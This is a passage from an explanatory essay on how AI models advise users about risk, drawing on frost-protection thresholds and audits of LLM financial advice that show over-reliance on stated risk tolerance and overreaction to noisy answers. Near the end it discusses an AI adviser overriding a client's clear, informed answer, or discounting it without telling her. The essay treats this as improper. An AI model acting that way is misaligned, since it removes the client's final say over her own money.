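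The wording of such a prompt can also introduce an error. The first grower's loss is six times the cost of protection, but a missed frost is only five times as bad for her as a false alarm, because preventing the loss would have cost her $1,000. Telling a model that a missed frost is six times as bad implies a threshold of 1/7 (14%) instead of 1/6 (17%).

The explicit rule is better for frost and other repeated decisions with known costs. The model can still collect the user's answers, flag that a buyer is coming tomorrow, and explain the result.

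### Imitating a user and advising one

Cho and colleagues suggest that if assigning a persona changes a model's answers appropriately, the model can give advice that matches an investor's preferences. But when a model answers as a risk-averse person would, it is predicting that person's choices, and an accurate prediction includes the person's mistakes as well as their preferences.

Suppose the first grower waits for a 30% chance of frost because she misreads 30% as 17%. A model that imitates her perfectly will leave the heaters off at 25%, but a good adviser will explain what 25% means and recommend protecting the crop. If she instead waits for 30% because she likes risk, and she stands by that choice, the adviser should also leave the heaters off at 25%.

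Models don't always imitate people's risk preferences well either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared lottery choices simulated by two ChatGPT models with those of real survey respondents in four datasets. The simulated respondents were generally more risk averse than the real ones, and their risk attitudes differed between English and Chinese prompts. A grower who asked for advice in her second language could get a different threshold for the same orchard.

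Imitating a person's choices and advising that person need different tests. To test imitation, a researcher can compare the model's choices with the person's. To test advice, the researcher needs the person's possible losses, a calibrated forecast and the threshold she endorses after seeing what she would lose by using it. The researcher can then calculate the excess loss from following the model. Replacing a persona's name with a real client's doesn't turn a test of imitation into a test of advice. Audits of financial advisers come closer to testing advice, because they vary a client's answers and record how the recommended portfolio changes.

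## Audits of AI financial advice

A typical audit of AI financial advice describes a client to a language model, asks how to invest the client's money, then changes one detail and asks again. The method suits finance because auditors can compare numerical recommendations, such as "60% in stocks", across clients. Finance also has legal standards for what advisers must consider. The EU's 2014 directive on investment services, MiFID II, requires advisers to ask about a client's ability to bear losses as well as their risk tolerance. The American rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest (2019), lists a client's financial situation, time horizon and need for ready cash alongside risk tolerance. An adviser who considers only the client's willingness to take risk therefore meets neither standard.

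### How much depends on one answer

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models use all the information they have about a client. They created 1,000 imaginary clients whose age, income, savings, debts, dependents, time horizon and risk tolerance varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

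To find out which facts drove the recommendations, Ross and Lo trained a simpler statistical model to predict each language model's allocations from the client's details. They calculated the share of predictive weight, s, that each detail carried, then added up the squares:

FC = Σ s²

The index of feature concentration equals 1 if a single detail carries all the weight and 0.1 if ten details carry equal weight. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's stock allocations, almost entirely because risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight.

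| Model | Weight on risk tolerance for stocks | Same, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo summarize the range as 57% to 88%, although their detailed results for stocks start slightly lower. They call the pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision with many relevant factors is reduced to a rule of thumb.

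Relying on one detail can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, the detail that mattered most was whether the client was saving for education, and one of the products was a college savings plan, which is of little use to a client without that goal. The result for stocks is more worrying because risk tolerance leaves out capacity for loss, which depends on most of the details that had little effect on the advice.

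Web search helped only in some cases. Risk tolerance's weight in GPT-4o's cash allocations fell from 82% to 42%, but its weight in stock allocations changed much less, and for GPT-5.4 Mini it rose. Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients, apparently because the models found the same current products. Ross and Lo interpret the lower concentration as a sign that models were using more of each client's details. But the simpler model also became worse at predicting most allocations, so some of the change may be randomness, and a search for interest rates provides no information about the client.

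### Why the audits reach different verdicts

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) were much more favorable in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. The portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones, and larger models responded more to investors' characteristics than smaller ones.

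The two studies mostly agree about what models do. Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues also found a strong response to stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate under portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, the best share of wealth to hold in stocks is

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ − r is the average return of stocks above that of a safe investment, σ is the standard deviation of stock returns, and γ is the client's risk aversion. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20%, a client with a γ of 2 should hold 62.5% in stocks and one with a γ of 5 should hold 25%. Wealth, income and age don't appear in the formula. An adviser who followed it perfectly would have the highest possible concentration on Ross and Lo's index.

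The formula leaves out debts, wages and when the client needs the money, which determine capacity for loss. Suppose two clients call themselves aggressive investors. One has $500,000 and 25 years until retirement, and the other has $20,000 for a house deposit in two years. A model that recommends 85% stocks to both follows their stated tolerance, but a 40% fall in the market would cost the second client $6,800 of her deposit.

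An audit can detect whether advice neglects users' capacity for loss only if it tests profiles with different capacities. The profiles that Fieberg and colleagues used differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, but not in income, savings or debt. The advice could therefore be suitable across all 64 profiles and still neglect capacity. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an earlier test by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, found that portfolios reflected risk capacity but were rather insensitive to the investment horizon. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models across 21 countries and found that they didn't account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it.

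Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used a different standard, the economic theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. They asked 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for advice, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year. Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to the theory than their actual choices did. Nearly everyone would have had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and their stock holdings would have declined with age after 45.

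The advice was worse at using savings to absorb a shock. After a job loss, it called for sharp spending cuts even when the simulated person had enough money to avoid them. Neglecting capacity for loss can therefore also make advice too cautious. A more structured prompt with fuller financial details produced smoother spending, which suggests that the prompts people had written were part of the problem.

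### Comparisons with human advisers

Human advisers are a useful comparison but a poor standard of correct advice. *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) found that professionals responded more than lay advisers to the investor's characteristics, but their advice also reflected their own risk aversion and income. In 2026 the same four researchers added a language model to the comparison. According to Bakshi and colleagues, its advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as that of either lay or professional advisers.

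That ratio doesn't show which side is wrong. People who let their own preferences influence their recommendations will respond too little to the client's. Bakshi and colleagues also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. A model that responds more strongly than those advisers may be closer to what its clients want, or it may be overreacting to a single noisy answer.

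Models can adjust their advice strongly to a user's tolerance for loss and still be cautious on average. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in a comparison recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, although advisers' fees would offset much of that difference.

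Some of the advice depends on details that don't reliably indicate an individual's tolerance for loss. In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, when Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, the recommended share in equity funds fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points. More information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that about a third of the gender gap in recommended holdings of diversified stock funds comes from labels like these, and the rest from differences in what men and women write. Fieberg and colleagues found no gender discrimination, but their study used only 64 profiles and could easily have missed a gap of 1.8 points.

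### The same client, two answers

All these audits take the client's stated tolerance as given. Bakshi and colleagues asked what happens to the advice when the same person answers the risk question differently on another day. They took 800 households from the American panel in which 41% of people had chosen a different statement after two years. They wrote two versions of each household's profile, which differed only in whether the risk answer came from 2007 or 2009. Both versions listed the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. Seven models then recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

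The table shows the average change in that percentage, in percentage points. The researchers also gave the models identical prompts twice for 200 of the households to measure how much their answers vary by chance.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
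| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a client with $37,000 in financial assets, a 30-point change moves about $11,000 into or out of stocks. The client could not know that ticking a neighbouring box on the form would have changed the advice so much.

The result doesn't depend on the financial crisis that fell between the two interviews. When 171 people in Basel and Berlin answered twice, six months apart with no crisis in between, the advice still moved by 11 to 18 points. Three different wordings of the prompt also made little difference.

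In another test, the researchers assigned each of 100 American households every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age or wealth. This supports Ross and Lo's finding with newer models, including one from Google.

### How much the advice should move

Advice should respond somewhat to a changed answer, because the answer contains information. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from psychological testing to estimate how much. Write x for the client's answer and m for the answer that the client's age, wealth and other facts would predict. The best estimate of the client's true attitude is then

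m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true attitude, and R² is the share that the client's facts predict. In the American panel, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21. The facts therefore leave 0.79 of the variance unexplained, of which 0.26 is true attitude and 0.53 is error. True attitude makes up 0.26/0.79 of this remainder, so λ is 0.33.

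Suppose a client's circumstances predict level 2 on the four-level scale, but she chooses level 3. The formula puts her attitude at 2.33. If she chooses level 2 the next time, the estimate falls by a third of a level, and her advice should change a third as much as it would if her attitude had really moved a full level.

To set a benchmark, Bakshi and colleagues needed each model's response to a perfectly reliable answer, so they told the models that answers to the question were very reliable and measured the response. Without that statement, five of the seven models responded almost as strongly. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% of its response and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%, both far above the 33% benchmark. By this measure, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

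The size of the excess depends on five assumptions. One is that an answer's error doesn't depend on the client's attitude, which can't be quite right because a client who truly wants no risk can only err toward more. Another is that each step in the answer changes the advice by the same amount, but advice can't go below 0% stocks. Bakshi and colleagues partly addressed both by repeating the calculation on a continuous scale, which raised λ to 0.40 and lowered the excess to between 2.0 and 2.7 times. A third is that errors are unrelated to the client's circumstances, which would be wrong if, for example, less educated clients misread the statements in a consistent direction.

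The most important assumption is that the correlation between the two answers measures reliability. If some people really changed their minds between 2007 and 2009, the reliability is higher than 0.47 and the answer should be discounted less.

| Assumed reliability | λ | Actual movement compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
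| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

The first three values come from real retests, and Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question with a reliability as high as 0.80. So the models probably overreact, but by an uncertain amount.

The remaining assumption is that telling a model to trust the answer reveals its standard for how attitude should affect advice. The model might instead treat the statement as a request to rely on the answer more heavily, or ignore it. Even a model that matched the benchmark exactly would only be consistent with its own standard, which could be a bad one.

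### Who gets the least stable advice

The recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 20 percentage points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and each change had a larger effect. The models limited stocks for older clients, so at the boldest answer on the 0–10 scale they recommended 85% stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 and over. A long time horizon justifies recommending more stocks to young clients, but it doesn't justify letting errors in their answers change the advice so much.

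Clients in the poorest third also received less stable advice than those in the richest third (17 points compared with 11). Most of that gap disappeared once Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for age, income and education. The poorest third were younger, and more of their changes involved the most cautious statement, where the recommended share of stocks drops close to zero. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so its results don't cover the people who might find a loss hardest to absorb.

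### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This made the advice steadier for all seven models, though only slightly for GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the note also changed the advice in a way that doesn't follow from the formula. The average recommended stock share rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. The models moved everyone toward a moderate portfolio and put more weight on age. The formula would have moved each client's stock share toward the level predicted from that client's circumstances, and would have changed the average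 recommendation by only about 2 points.

Asking more questions didn't clearly help either. Three extra questions about how likely the client was to buy particular investments reduced the swings, but they reduced the differences between clients by about as much. They also made the advice 6 to 12 points more cautious. Because these questions concerned specific products, a proper set of questions about general tolerance for loss might still work better.

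The most promising remedy was to ask the client about the discrepancy. For 200 households, the researchers set up a case in which today's answer was one level away from the previous one. In one version, the client said she had misunderstood the question and her previous answer still held, so a good adviser should ignore the new answer. In another, she said she had deliberately changed her mind, so the adviser should follow the new answer.

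| What happened before the advice | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Warning that the answer is noisy | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halved the response to both mistakes and real changes because it gave the model no way to tell them apart. Asking the question separated them almost perfectly. This worked nearly as well when the researchers put the question and reply into a single prompt, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

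Claude Sonnet 5.5's response to a deliberate change rose from 23 points to 32 after the client confirmed the change. This model had also discounted unconfirmed answers the most. A sensible adviser would react mildly to an unexplained change and fully to a confirmed one, although 23 points is not a mild reaction.

This test shows the best that a clarifying question could do, because the researchers supplied the question and scripted perfectly clear replies. The question let clients say they were uncertain, but none of the scripted clients did. Real people may give vague replies, or defend their latest answer to avoid looking inconsistent. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) also found that models struggled when a person's needs conflicted.

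The question would still work better than the warning even if many clients answered it wrongly. If one in ten of the clients who had made a mistake wrongly confirmed the new answer, the average movement after a mistake would rise from 1.9 points to about 5. It would reach 17.8 points, the average with the warning, only if nearly half of them did so. A larger limitation is that the method needs an earlier answer for comparison, which a new client doesn't have. An adviser would instead have to look for conflicts within what the new client has said, such as wanting high returns but refusing to accept any loss.

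### When questioning an answer becomes an override

When clients state their tolerance for loss, they are both estimating it, which they may do wrongly, and instructing the adviser, which they are entitled to do. Statistics can improve the estimate but can't settle whether the adviser may depart from the instruction.

A client with $37,000 says she wants no financial risk but gets a recommendation to put 22% in stocks. If the market then falls by 40%, she loses about $3,300. She may have ticked the wrong box and would have welcomed the stocks. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the recommendation corrects her answer if it was an error and overrides it if she meant it, and that one answer isn't enough to tell which.

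Discounting clients' stated tolerance for loss may make advice more accurate on average and so benefit clients as a group. This is a fair argument for discounting when nobody can reach the client, but a weak one when one question would settle the matter. The adviser then has no good reason to let other people's errors worsen the advice given to clients who meant what they said. Discounting a client's answer without telling her is worse still, since she can't object to a change she doesn't know about.

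When an AI adviser doubts a client's stated tolerance for loss, it is correcting her if it has a specific reason and she has the final say. Good reasons include an answer that differs from last year's, one that conflicts with something else she has said, or a sign that she has misunderstood a term. The adviser is overriding her if it acts on its own estimate after she has given a clear and informed answer. An unusual answer isn't a sufficient reason for doubt, because some people do have unusual attitudes to risk, and personal advice should help them most.

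A client can be wrong about her capacity for loss in a way that she can't be wrong about her willingness to take risks, so the two need different treatment. If she wants 85% stocks for a deposit she needs in two years, the adviser can recommend a smaller share without disputing her attitude to risk. Low capacity can therefore justify advising less risk than a client would tolerate, but high capacity can't justify advising more, because being able to bear a loss doesn't mean she should accept one. The adviser can still show a wealthy, cautious client how much income her caution is likely to cost, since she may see caution as a means to another goal rather than value it for its own sake.

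An adviser's questions can also pressure clients. An adviser that questioned every cautious answer and accepted every bold one would push its clients toward risk, even if each question sounded neutral. In the clarification test, half of the households moved toward more risk and half toward less, and a real adviser should be equally ready to question bold and cautious answers. It should also stop asking once it has a clear reply, because a client who keeps hearing the same question may change her answer just to end the conversation.

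Clients who are unsure are harder to advise because they may have no settled attitude toward risk. Their own earlier answers are a better guide than the average answer of people with similar incomes, so an AI adviser could average their answers over time, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest for returning clients. It could also describe the options in dollars, for example by saying that one portfolio might lose $3,000 in a bad year and another $9,000. If a client then chooses readily, her uncertainty was probably about the wording of the statements rather than about risk.

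An assistant that advises the first grower faces the same choice. Her cost–loss ratio is 17%, but she says she would protect her crop only when the forecast probability is above 30%. She may have misread the question. Or a night of heating may also deprive her of sleep she values at $800, in which case 30% is right. The assistant could accept her figure, multiply its distance from 17% by 0.33 to get a threshold of 21%, or ask her about it. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the excess cost per night is as follows.

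| What the assistant does | If she misread the question | If heating costs her sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 30% | $53 | $0 |
| Uses 21% | $6 | $24 |
| Asks, and gets a correct reply | $0 | $0 |

The discount is a reasonable compromise if she has gone to bed and the assistant must set the heaters itself. But the 0.33 comes from one question about investing, and nobody has measured how reliably growers state their frost thresholds. The assistant can ask her about the 30% without that measurement.
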